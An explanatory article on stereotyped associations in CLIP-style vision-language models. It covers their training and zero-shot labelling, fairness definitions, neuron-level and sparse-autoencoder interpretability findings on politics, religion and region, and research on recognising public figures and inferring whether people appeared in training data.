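# Bias and stereotyped associations about people in CLIP and other vision-language models

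## How CLIP-style models represent people

Vision-language models are machine learning models that learn from images and text together so that they can relate one to the other. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP learned from captioned images on the web to turn pictures and phrases into points in a shared space, where a picture of a dog lies close to the words "a photo of a dog". Many of those images show people, so CLIP also places faces closer to some words than to others, including words for jobs, character, crime, religion and politics. Some of these associations describe what a picture shows, while stereotyped associations tie a group of people to a trait, role or judgement for which the picture gives no evidence.

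CLIP-style models label photographs, rank image search results and process the pictures users send to chat assistants, so an association inside a model can affect people who have never heard of CLIP.

### Two encoders and a matching task

CLIP is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. Such a pair is generally called a "CLIP-style encoder". The usual measure of how well an image and a text match is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

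In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe training OpenAI's CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from public sources on the internet. To cover many visual concepts, they looked for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 search terms. These included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, as well as the titles of its more heavily searched articles. They did not filter or curate the pairs, and they acknowledge that CLIP learns many social biases from them.

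The team first trained a network to predict the words of each caption, but this was slow. Contrastive training, in which the model learns to match whole captions to images, was much more efficient. At each step, CLIP's encoders processed a batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs. Combining every image with every caption in the batch gives just over a billion possible pairings, of which only 32,768 are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of all the others.

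In symbols, let $x_i$ be the embedding of image $i$ and $y_i$ the embedding of its caption, both scaled to length 1, so that the product $x_i \cdot y_j$ is their cosine similarity. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write the quantity that training minimises as

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

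The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption, out of all the captions in the batch, given the image. The right-hand fraction is the probability that it assigns to the right image, out of all the images in the batch, given the caption. The loss is zero if all these probabilities are 1, and it grows as they fall. The model learns the scale $t$ along with its other parameters. Without it, the probabilities would stay low because cosines only run from −1 to 1. With $t=1$, even a perfect match among 32,767 exact opposites would get a probability of about 0.02%.

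This formula doesn't distinguish good evidence from bad. If captions with the word "nurse" accompany pictures of women more often than pictures of men, a woman's face helps to pick out the right caption, just as a uniform does, and the loss falls if the encoders use both. The formula also counts every other caption in the batch as wrong, an assumption that Zhai and colleagues call noisy and imperfect. If a batch contains pictures of two surgeons with nearly the same caption, the loss still pushes each picture away from the other's caption, and the surgeons' looks may be among the few differences between the pictures. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labels the people in a public web dataset to investigate how much of a model's bias comes directly from such patterns in the data and how much the model adds.

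### From similarities to labels

A trained CLIP model can sort images into categories that nobody specified during training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes some labels, usually short phrases such as "a photo of a teacher", and the text encoder embeds them. The model then compares the image's embedding with each label's embedding and returns the closest label. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

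To turn similarities into probabilities, CLIP multiplies each one by the scale $t$ and applies a softmax. If $s_k$ is the image's similarity to label $k$, the probability of that label is

$$p_k=\frac{e^{t s_k}}{\sum_m e^{t s_m}}$$

Radford and colleagues capped the scale at 100 to keep training stable. Suppose a plain portrait has cosine similarities of 0.26 with "a photo of a doctor", 0.24 with "a photo of a teacher" and 0.22 with "a photo of a thief". Multiplying by 100 gives 26, 24 and 22, which the softmax turns into probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. A cosine gap of 0.02 therefore makes one label more than seven times as probable as the next. A gap of 0.05 would make it almost 150 times as probable.

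The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the similarities. If the three similarities had been 0.16, 0.14 and 0.12, because none of the labels suited the picture, the probabilities would have been the same. They must add up to 100%, so the model always assigns the person some label, even when the portrait gives no hint of an occupation. The 87% reflects how well "doctor" matches the picture compared with the two other labels the user wrote, not the chance that the sitter is a doctor. If the user deletes "doctor", the probability of "teacher" rises from 12% to 88%, even though the picture and the model haven't changed.

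Whoever writes the labels is partly responsible for the model's output. Radford and colleagues call this work "class design". They point out that any developer can define a class and the model will return some result, as when someone uses it to sort pictures from a department store for shoplifters. Wording also affects the results. On ImageNet, putting "a photo of a" before the label raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the label alone, and averaging over 80 different phrasings added another 3.5. An experiment on people that uses one phrasing and one list of labels therefore measures the model only with that combination, and it must be repeated with other wordings to show that the result doesn't depend on them.

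### The models in use

CLIP has many relatives. OpenCLIP is an open-source project that trains models by CLIP's method on public data, which makes it useful for tracing a bias to its source. SigLIP, which Zhai and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, keeps the two encoders but changes the loss. Instead of a contest between captions, it judges every image-text pair separately and gives the pair a probability of

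$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)}}$$

where $b$ is a second learned number. These probabilities need not add up to one, so all the labels can score low for a picture that none of them fits. A user who simply takes the top label throws that advantage away.

Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (*SigLIP 2*, 2025) trained SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP, on WebLI, a collection of 10 billion images with text in 109 languages. They drew 90% of the pairs from English pages. They also added training tasks, such as writing captions for regions of an image, and filtered the data to weaken some associations with gender. Among models of one common size, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet is 68.3% for CLIP, 70.2% for OpenCLIP, 76.2% for SigLIP and 78.2% for SigLIP 2.

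Generative vision-language models, which take an image and a prompt and write text, often build on these encoders. The usual design keeps the image encoder, drops the text encoder, and adds a projector, a small network that converts the image encoder's output into a form the language model can process like words. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL follows this design. Its image encoder starts from the published SigLIP 2 weights and is trained further, and a two-layer projector connects it to the language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared 70 image encoders in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They left each encoder unchanged, training first the projector alone and then the projector and language model together.

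Most current models still use a separately pretrained image encoder, but Kimi K3 trains its own from scratch together with the language model, according to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's experiments, an encoder trained from scratch did as well at answering questions about images as a separately pretrained one when total computation was equal, which suggests that the separate stage is unnecessary. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a family in which most sizes have a frozen image encoder, while the 12-billion-parameter model has none and feeds patches of the image almost directly to the language model. In image search too, many of the strongest embedding models retrain a language model alongside its encoders, according to *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026).

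Findings about bias in CLIP may not fully carry over to generative models that use a CLIP-style encoder. A model with a frozen encoder contains the same image network that the bias studies examined, but it usually uses a different output from that network. The studies compare text with one embedding of the whole image, while the language model typically receives a separate vector for each small patch, taken before the encoder pools them into that embedding. The language model does not receive the text embeddings, and its own training also affects what it writes. Findings about CLIP apply less directly if the encoder is trained further. For a model without such an encoder, a result on CLIP or SigLIP at most suggests what models can learn from web data.

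### Four things called bias

Writers on these models use "bias" for at least four things. The first is unequal accuracy, where the model makes more mistakes about one group than about another. The second is uneven representation, where some groups appear more often than others. A search for "a person" that returns mostly men is uneven even though every result is correct. The third is stereotyped association, where the model links a group to something the image gives no evidence for, as when a plain portrait scores higher with "thief" because of the sitter's apparent race. The fourth is an association that reflects a real frequency in the world, as when a model links nurses with women and most nurses in the country are women.

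A model can do well on one measure of bias and badly on another. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP's gender labels were more than 95% accurate for every race category in FairFace, a set of face photographs, but that it assigned crime-related labels to some of those categories far more often than to others. Tschannen and colleagues measured how often a model associates a random object, such as a car, with men rather than women. One version of SigLIP favoured men more than 85% of the time, about 35.5 points from an even split. Filtering reduced this to 7.3 points in the matching version of SigLIP 2. But when they compared accuracy across household incomes and world regions, SigLIP 2 showed little or no improvement, and the gap between rich and poor homes stayed about the same.

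Stereotyped associations matter even when nobody loses a job or a loan because of them. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models*, distinguish allocational harm, the uneven distribution of resources or opportunities, from representational harm, which covers unfavourable portrayal of a group and failure to recognise its members. For example, an image-recognition program labelled photos of Black people "gorilla", which is a representational harm in itself.

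The hard case is the association that matches a real frequency. Two common definitions of fairness disagree about it. Write $\hat{Y}=1$ when the model applies a label, $Y=1$ when the label is true, and $Z$ for the group. Demographic parity requires the model to apply the label to both groups at the same rate:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1\mid Z=0)=\Pr(\hat{Y}=1\mid Z=1)$$

Equality of odds makes the same comparison separately among people for whom the label is true and among people for whom it is false. Suppose a collection has 5,000 photographs of women and 5,000 of men, and 900 of the women and 100 of the men are nurses. A model that finds 95% of the nurses in each group, with no false identifications, returns 855 women and 95 men. It satisfies equality of odds, and 90% of the people it returns are women, the same share as among the nurses. But it fails demographic parity because it labels 17% of the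 women and 2% of the men as nurses. To pass, it would have to miss most of the women who are nurses or label men as nurses who are not. Lee and colleagues report this as the standard objection to demographic parity, which rules out the most accurate model when the true label is strongly correlated with the group.

The objection is weaker for a page of search results. A page with room for 50 pictures can show 25 women and 25 men from this collection of 900 women and 100 men, all of them nurses. Whether it should depends on the purpose of the page, not on accuracy. Model error can also account for part of an imbalance. If the model finds 95% of the women but only 70% of the men, it returns 855 women and 70 men, and the share of women rises from 90% to 92%. Someone who saw only the results could easily mistake the whole imbalance for a fact about nursing.

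The frequencies a model learns also need not match a census, because they come from the pictures people chose to publish and the words they chose to put next to them. Even an accurate frequency describes only a group. If nine in ten nurses are women, that does not show that the woman in a particular portrait is a nurse, since most women are not. This seems a nearly decisive objection to labeling individuals from such frequencies, because an accurate statistic does not supply evidence about a person's work when the picture shows none.

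Researchers also disagree about whether an association inside a model is a fault before anyone has used the model. Bias in the embeddings themselves is called intrinsic bias, and Lee and colleagues describe two positions on it. One is that intrinsic bias does not always carry over into a model's applications, that some learned features of gender and race are harmless or even necessary for good performance, and that removing them often makes the model worse. The other is that nobody can guarantee that a bias in the embeddings will stay there. Both positions can be right about different features. A model that could not distinguish women from men would fail at a search for "a woman on a bicycle", but this does not justify keeping an association between a face and "thief".

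### Perceived gender, race and age

All of these measurements require sorting people into groups, and researchers usually can't ask the people in web images how they identify. Studies therefore record perceived gender, race or age, as judged from appearance by an annotator or a classifier, which may differ from the person's own identity. Lee and colleagues note that annotators' biases are unavoidable unless the people in the pictures describe themselves. Some researchers label skin tone instead of race, using the six-step Fitzpatrick scale or the ten-step Monk scale, although the Fitzpatrick scale works less well for darker skin.

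FairFace's categories are crude, with only two for gender and seven for race. Radford and colleagues used them so that their results could be compared with earlier work, and wrote that they did not mean to endorse such reductive categories.

People also disagree about how to label race and ethnicity in pictures. Two annotators who labeled 648 pictures for Girrbach and colleagues reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.654, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They often disagreed about who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who looked East Asian or Southeast Asian. The automatic classifier agreed with the annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.638. For gender, the classifier never confused male with female, but it sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing when most of the person was hidden.

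Perceived attributes are in one respect the right thing to record when studying stereotypes, because the model has only the picture, and so do people who might treat a stranger differently based on looks. But a finding about "Black men" in this literature is about people whom a person or a program labeled as Black men. Random labeling errors tend to blur real differences between groups. Errors shared by the labels and the model under study are harder to deal with. Girrbach and colleagues, for example, built their classifier by retraining a SigLIP model, a close relative of the models whose bias they wanted to explain. Where both associate the same clothes or setting with a gender, the label and the association are no longer independent.

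## Neurons that respond to politicians, religions and regions

The first close study of where CLIP stores its associations with people examined individual neurons. A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a learned weight, adds up the products and passes on a result, called its activation. Researchers say that a neuron "fires" for an image when its activation is high. Training adjusts the weights until the network matches images with captions well. Nobody assigns meanings to the neurons, so people try to work out afterwards what each one responds to.

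In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied individual neurons in four of OpenAI's CLIP models, most thoroughly in a mid-sized one called RN50x4. They looked at the last convolutional layer of the image encoder, which has about 2,560 neurons in RN50x4 and feeds the step that produces the image embedding. Many neurons each responded to one idea in several forms. For example, one fired for photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and pictures of the word "spider".

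These results describe convolutional networks trained on data OpenAI collected in 2019, while most CLIP-style encoders since then have been transformers, which have a different structure. Even the four models differed, partly by chance, in which people and regions had their own neurons. The study shows what kinds of association a CLIP model can contain, but gives little reason to expect the same neurons in SigLIP 2.

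### How to read a neuron

One method is feature visualisation, in which a program repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to raise the neuron's activation, producing a synthetic picture of what the neuron responds to. If a neuron responds to several kinds of picture, the result can be a meaningless blend, so Goh and colleagues added a term that steers the calculation towards a theme, such as faces or text. They also searched a large image collection for the pictures that activated each neuron most, and did the same with pictures of English words.

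From this evidence, the researchers judged 38 of a sample of 50 neurons (76%) interpretable. Another nine responded to several unrelated things, each of which the researchers could identify, and they could not interpret the remaining three. The 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88% accounts for sampling error but not for the researchers' own judgement of what counted as interpretable.

The images that activate a neuron most strongly are rare, and weaker activations can follow a different pattern. For a few neurons, the team therefore divided the full range of activations into equal steps and drew the same number of images for each step from a collection like CLIP's training data. They sorted the images into categories by hand without seeing the activations. To fill the outermost steps, they had to run millions of images through the model. One author, Nick Cammarata, labelled more than 1,500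 images for this analysis, and the article gives no measure of how often a second person would have agreed with his labels.

The plots show what share of the images at a given activation belong to a category, but not what share of the category's images reach that activation. If 95 of 100 images at the top of the range show a certain politician, thousands of other pictures of that politician may still have activations near zero, along with millions of unrelated images.

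### The Donald Trump neuron

Donald Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every model. They think a model is more likely to develop a neuron for a public figure who appears in many training pictures and provokes strong reactions. They suspect that data from 2016 would also have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron.

The team labelled about 650 images for the Trump neuron. More than 90% of those with an activation above 30 standard deviations related to Trump. These are the neuron's own standard deviations over the dataset, counted from zero. The activations have much thicker tails than a bell curve, on which a value of 30 would practically never occur. The neuron fired for photographs, caricatures and effigies of Trump and for "Make America Great Again" hats. It fired less strongly for Mike Pence, Trump's first vice-president, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser.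 To compare individuals, the team searched Google Images for eleven public figures "giving a speech at a microphone", discarded pictures without a clear view of the face, and took each person's median activation. The results matched the researchers' informal sense of how closely people connect each figure with Trump.

The most negative activations came from a mixed group that included the musicians Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game Fortnite, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. Only four of the labelled images concerned Black or gay rights, so the team then tested the top ten Google Images results for "black rights" and for "gay rights" and found activations of roughly −3 to −6 standard deviations. Rainbow flags and photographs of King consistently scored −4 or lower, while a picture of Black teenagers with raised fists scored −2.5.

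Twenty images are weak evidence that CLIP had learned who opposes whom in politics, especially without a comparison group from unrelated searches, and a video game is not a political opponent. The negative values were also recorded before the layer's last step, which turns every negative number into zero, so the neuron passes on the same zero for a photograph of King as for any other image with a negative value.

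### Places, religion and ethnicity

Goh and colleagues found that ethnicity appeared mostly in region neurons, which respond to a part of the world. Such a neuron may fire for the names of countries and cities, for local buildings, clothes and wildlife, for prominent public figures and for faces of the region's most common ethnic group. Many fire for the right part of an unlabelled world map. For 64 of RN50x4's neurons (2.5%), the five most activating words were all explicitly geographic. Including words with a weaker link to a place, such as "hockey" for Canada, the team estimated that about 4% of the neurons were regional, or up to 8% on a looser definition.

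Other neurons responded mainly to a subject but also to a place associated with it. An entrepreneurship neuron fired for California, a cold neuron for the Arctic, a terrorism neuron for the Middle East and an immigration neuron for Latin America. The researchers describe the last two links as Americentric or even racist. In a post that accompanied the article, OpenAI reported a neuron that fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas, the same pairing as in the photo-labelling failure mentioned earlier. The post gives no activations for this neuron, so it is unclear whether it responded to both about equally or strongly to one and faintly to the other, and whether it responded to more than colour.

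The link between terrorism and Islam has more numerical support. One neuron fired for pictures of the words "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Horror", and also for "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". To check that this was more than a quirk of one neuron, Goh and colleagues compared words by the image encoder's activations as a whole. Let $a_w$ be the vector of activations for a picture of the word $w$, and let $\bar a$ be the average of these vectors over 10,000 English words. The similarity of two words $u$ and $w$ is then

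$$\frac{(a_u-\bar a)\cdot(a_w-\bar a)}{\lVert a_u-\bar a\rVert\,\lVert a_w-\bar a\rVert}$$

After the subtraction, the similarity between "Terrorist" and "Muslims" was 0.52, higher than between "Terrorist" and any other word that did not contain "terror". The subtraction is essential because every picture shows black text on a white background. Without it, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" have a similarity of about 0.98, largely because of the shared background. The ranking is better evidence than the 0.52, which has no fixed meaning.

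This calculation uses pictures of words, so it doesn't show that a photograph of a Muslim lies close to "terrorist". However, Girrbach and colleagues describe similar evidence from other images. On MMBias, a later benchmark, CLIP linked images representing Islam with words such as "terrorist" and "oppression" more strongly than it did images representing Christianity.

The response to ethnicity is clearest in the Africa neurons. RN50x4 had three of them, about 4% of its region neurons, although the researchers put Africa's share of the world's population at about 15%. They labelled more than 400 images for one of the three. Flags, country names, maps and other national symbols activated it most strongly. Medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to depend mostly on the ethnicity of the people in the picture, as the labeller perceived it. The researchers suggest this is because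 almost any picture of a person gives some weak evidence of a region, while a flag gives strong evidence but seldom appears.

That is a reasonable way to guess where a photograph comes from, but it represents people poorly. By this account, a portrait of a Black woman in Chicago would probably activate an Africa neuron to some degree, though her looks are the only thing in the picture that connects her with Africa. The researchers' label, the East Africa neuron, is also doubtful, because the country name the neuron responded to most strongly was Ghana, which is in West Africa. They acknowledge that they lacked the cultural knowledge to appreciate how the three neurons differed.

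### From a neuron to the model's output

Finding a neuron that responds to both terrorism and Islam shows that the model associates the two, but not how often the association changes a label or a search result. A list of neurons can overstate or understate that effect.

The vast majority of the people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own. CLIP represents them by combinations of neurons, often for related things, as when the Trump neuron contributes to representing Pence. It represents places this way too. OpenAI noted that CLIP could often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, but the team never found a San Francisco neuron or an obvious combination such as "California" plus "city". An auditor who checked neurons one at a time could therefore miss a harmful association spread across hundreds of them.

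A list of neurons that respond to sensitive topics can also make harmless ones look like evidence of bias. CLIP had a neuron for hate speech and sexual content, and Goh and colleagues point out that it might help the model match hateful images with captions that refute them. Similarly, a neuron for Islam that fires for mosques helps people search for pictures of mosques, but it becomes a problem when it also raises the score of an unrelated label.

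Whether it does so can be worked out, at least roughly. If $a$ is the vector of neuron activations for an image and $t$ is the embedding of a text, Goh and colleagues approximate the match between them as

$$\frac{a^{\top}W\,t}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

where $W$ is a fixed matrix that comes from the model's weights. The product $Wt$ then gives the weight that a particular text places on each neuron. The team calculated these weights for a list of emotion words. "Pressured" drew on a neuron for Asian culture, "accepted" on the LGBT neuron and "confident" on a neuron for overweight people. "Stressed" and "anxious" drew on a mental illness neuron.

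These associations are closer to stereotypes in use, since they connect a neuron to a description that CLIP might assign to a picture. To test the approximation, the team took the neuron with the largest weight for each displayed emotion, artificially raised its activation on a blank image and confirmed that the emotion word's score rose. This causal test was limited because it covered only the top neuron for each emotion, which need not be the sensitive one, and because a blank image with one boosted neuron is far from an ordinary photograph.

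The team noticed that a neuron for piggy banks also responded to dollar signs. When they overlaid dollar signs on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a classifier that used CLIP's image features labelled 36.4% of them as piggy banks. They report no comparable test of the terrorism, immigration or gorilla neurons, so the 2021 work gives strong reason to look for biased labels but does not show how often they occur.

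### Effects that pass through later layers

Later researchers found it harder to interpret single neurons in CLIP's transformer models. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) studied a 12-layer image encoder whose neurons have almost no direct effect on the output. Researchers can instead use ablation, replacing a neuron's activation with its average and measuring what changes. This tends to understate the neuron's role, because many neurons store the same concept and later parts of the network can compensate for the loss.

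Gandelsman and colleagues instead calculated each neuron's second-order effect, which is its contribution to the output through the later attention heads. These heads are the parts of a transformer that combine information from different patches of the image. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 29.6% when they replaced the second-order effect of every neuron in a layer with its average, but only to 52.3% when they averaged the activations instead and let the rest of the network respond. A neuron can therefore matter even if removing it seems to have little effect.

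They also found that each neuron's effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images. A test that averages over a large, general set of images could easily miss a neuron that has a harmful association but affects only a few kinds of image.

Each neuron's effect lies close to a single direction in the embedding space, so the team could describe it with words whose text embeddings add up to nearly the same direction. The descriptions often mixed unrelated things, and one combined stretch limousines and yachts with pinstriped suits. To test whether such overlaps could cause errors, the team generated pictures of one object together with several things that shared neurons with a second object. For dogs and deer, CLIP misclassified an average of 22.7 out of 100 such pictures, compared with 0.3 when the team chose the neurons at random. For horses and cars, the average was 5.3. If this carries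 over to people, a neuron shared by a group and an insulting concept would cause occasional errors, in pictures that happen to contain the right combination of cues.

### Splitting activations into clearer features

Since neurons mix concepts, researchers now often break the activations into other units. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features while using only a few of them for each image. In its simplest form it turns the activations $v$ into feature strengths $\phi(v)$ and then into a reconstruction $\hat v$:

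$$\phi(v)=\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(v-b)\right),\qquad \hat v=W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}\phi(v)+b$$

Here $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero, and the matrices and $b$ are learned. Training minimises $\lVert v-\hat v\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\phi(v)\rVert_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most of the feature strengths to zero. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for one concept.

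*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces a score that is high when the images that activate a unit resemble one another. In a large CLIP transformer, the best ordinary neuron in each layer scored 0.01, while the best sparse features scored between 0.57 and 1.00. In a study where 71 people chose which of two sets of images seemed more focused on one thing, the majority choice agreed with the score 79% of the time. Goh and colleagues found 76% of neurons interpretable. Their result is compatible with the 0.01 because they studied a different type of network and relied heavily on the images that activated each neuron most strongly, while the score also counts weaker activations.

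The clearer features leave out part of the information in the model's activations. With 20 active features per image, the autoencoder accounted for 66.8% of the variation in the activations, and with one feature for only 31.3%. Anyone who examined only the features would miss an association in the part left over. Training the model itself to use sparse features may avoid this problem. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes doing this with competitive performance and no separate autoencoder.

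Several groups have used these methods to look for associations with people. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, identified more than 120 named concepts in CLIP, including "ireland" and "germany". They then trained a gender classifier on CLIP embeddings of celebrity photographs. Strengthening the features for "bearded" or "glasses" in an image moved the classifier towards "male", and strengthening "blonde" moved it towards "female". Glasses, unlike beards, are a poor visual cue to perceived gender, but this association may come from the celebrity photographs used to train the classifier rather than from CLIP.

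The same doubt applies to *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024), which breaks embeddings down into everyday words. For images labelled "woman", the ten most common concepts included "bra" and "swimwear". For "man", the only clothing words in the top fifty were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". Someone would have to check the photographs to tell whether CLIP accurately described a skewed collection, in which many of the women wore swimwear, or added a stereotype.

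### Spread-out cues and tests of cause

Perceived gender doesn't seem to be encoded in any one place. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, sorted sparse features by whether images or text activated them more, and used a classifier's gender labels as their reference. When they removed all the image-dominated features, most of the gender information survived. The average probability of an image's original label fell from 0.834 to 0.785, compared with 0.815 when they removed random features. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) likewise reports that gender cues in celebrity photographs are spread over several parts of the face and do not reduce to one concept. However, *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) traces gender bias in predictions of people's professions to a small set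 of attention heads. These findings are compatible, since a network can recognise gender from many cues and still use it for a particular judgement through only a few attention heads.

An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, searched for "social neurons", sparse features specific to a perceived gender, age or race. They looked for features active for at least 90% of one group's images and less than 90% of every other group's, then kept the one with the highest average strength. This rule allows features that are barely specific to a group, such as one active for 91% of women and 89% of men. Switching off the selected features made image search results less skewed, which is better evidence that they matter than the selection rule alone.

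What a feature responds to and how much it affects a prediction are separate questions, as Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, emphasise. They define a feature's contribution to the match between an image $x$ and a text $t$ as the change in their cosine similarity $y$ when the feature's strength $a_j$ goes to zero:

$$R_j(x,t)=y(x,t)-y(x,t)\big|_{a_j=0}$$

They estimate this from the slope of $y$, which avoids a separate run for every feature. Across several CLIP models, they found hundreds of features that contributed to predictions for unexpected reasons, such as a word with two meanings or text visible in the image. The same calculation could show whether a feature for Islam raises the score of "terrorist" for a particular portrait, the step missing from the 2021 evidence.

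The nearest modern counterpart to CLIP's region neurons comes from generative vision-language models. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that were more active for questions about one culture than about others. They covered 25 cultures, defined mostly by country and language, and asked all the questions in English. With their best method, switching off 1% of neurons at a time lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points on the matching culture and 0.6 on the others. In Pangea-7B, the drops were 4.3 and 0.7 points. In a version of LLaVA, they were only 1.4 and 0.6, so the selected neurons were much less specific to one culture.

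These results show that region-linked neurons can affect answers, but the effect is modest even in the two models where it is clearest. The neurons were in the language-model part of each system, whereas Goh and colleagues studied the image encoder. The questions tested cultural knowledge, such as recognising an Indian sweet, so a fall in accuracy shows that the model lost knowledge about a place, but not whether it associates people from there with terrorism or crime.

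## Recognising public figures and reading politics into images

CLIP has a neuron for Donald Trump but none for most of the other people it can recognise. It learned people's names from captions that also contained other words about them, such as their party or their films. CLIP can therefore associate a photograph of a well-known person with things that have little to do with how the person looks.

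### Naming celebrities

Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, measured how well CLIP can name people in photographs. They used zero-shot classification with celebrities' names as the labels and pictures from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. The best of four CLIP models chose the right name for 59.2% of pictures with 100 names to choose from, 43.3% with 1,000 and 42.2% with 2,000. Random guessing would give 1%, 0.1% and 0.05%. RN50x4, the network in which Goh and colleagues did most of their search for neurons, reached 37.3% with 2,000 names.

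Dedicated face-recognition systems did better than this at the time, but CLIP had no training for the task beyond its captions. The averages also do not show whether CLIP names some groups of people more reliably than others. Agarwal and colleagues note that CelebA contains more people with lighter skin, and that they could not control for race, gender or age.

### How few pictures a model needs

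Tests on CelebA show that CLIP can recognise famous faces, but not how famous a person has to be. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) approaches this question through a privacy test, the Identity Inference Attack, which checks whether a model's training data included captioned pictures of a particular person. The tester needs only the person's name, some photographs and the ability to query the model.

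The tester mixes the real name into a list of 1,000 candidates and puts every name into 21 phrasings, such as "a photo of" followed by the name. For each phrasing $n$, CLIP picks a name for each of up to 30 photographs, and the most frequent choice becomes the prediction $z_n^*$. The score is the number of phrasings that produce the real name:

$$S=\sum_{n=1}^{21}\mathbb{1}\left[z_n^*=z_{\text{real}}\right]$$

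If $S$ is at least 1, the tester concludes that the person was in the training data.

The researchers first tried this on OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million image-text pairs. They had trouble finding people who were not in it. All 507 actors they took from a standard face dataset appeared in the captions, and so did 10 of the 18 European actors they had picked in the hope that they would be missing. They tested the attack on 144 people who appeared fewer than 300 times and the eight who didn't appear at all. It detected more than 69% of the 144 and wrongly flagged none of the eight. Eight people are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, because even if the true rate were 30%, a test on eight people would show none about 6% of the time.

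A second experiment is more conclusive because the researchers controlled the training data. They trained 18 small CLIP models on 2.8 million image-text pairs, to which they added between 1 and 75 captioned pictures of each of 100 actors. They left out another 100 actors. With 75 pictures per person, the attack detected more than 95% of the included actors and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.8% of the excluded ones. The models had learned who the actors were even though they performed poorly by other measures, with only about 14% to 21% accuracy on ImageNet.

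The attack often worked with far fewer pictures. It detected about two in three people with 10 pictures each among the 2.8 million, and 24.9% of people with a single picture. In one of the LAION-400M models, it detected about three in five people with 25 to 50 pictures each among 400 million. Many local politicians, academics and minor officials must have that many captioned pictures online.

Hintersdorf and colleagues argue that false alarms are nearly impossible because the chance of picking the right name from 1,000 is 0.1% for each photograph, and the attack requires the right name for many photographs. That calculation assumes the model's errors are random and independent. But 30 pictures of one person show the same face, and CLIP might consistently pick a name merely because it fits the person's apparent gender or ethnicity. The 100 absent actors are better evidence, since such a bias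 would have produced false alarms among them.

These links complicate any study that uses politicians to find out how CLIP treats men and women, or Black and white people, in general. For example, the labels CLIP gives to members of Congress may partly reflect what it learned about those individuals. Political researchers often use dedicated software to identify people and CLIP for other tasks. *Strong Men Create Good Memes* (2026), a study of Russian far-right memes, used Amazon's face-recognition service to find the politicians and CLIP to group the images by theme. *Double-Edged Sword of Mediated Visibility* (2026), a study of US legislators on television, used CLIP only to pick out the split-screen shots.

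### GPT-4o and the German candidates

Generative models can also identify politicians. *Seeing Candidates at Scale* (Achmann-Denkler, Haim and Wolff, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with FaceNet512, a specialised face-recognition model, on Instagram pictures that five German parties and their leading candidates posted in the two weeks before the 2021 federal election. It scored both models against human annotators' labels, mainly using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of identifications that are right) with recall (the share of a candidate's appearances that the model finds). On Instagram stories, which disappear after 24 hours, GPT-4o averaged 0.89 and FaceNet512 averaged 0.74. On permanent posts, which had more professional photographs, GPT-4o scored 0.91 and FaceNet512 scored 0.87.

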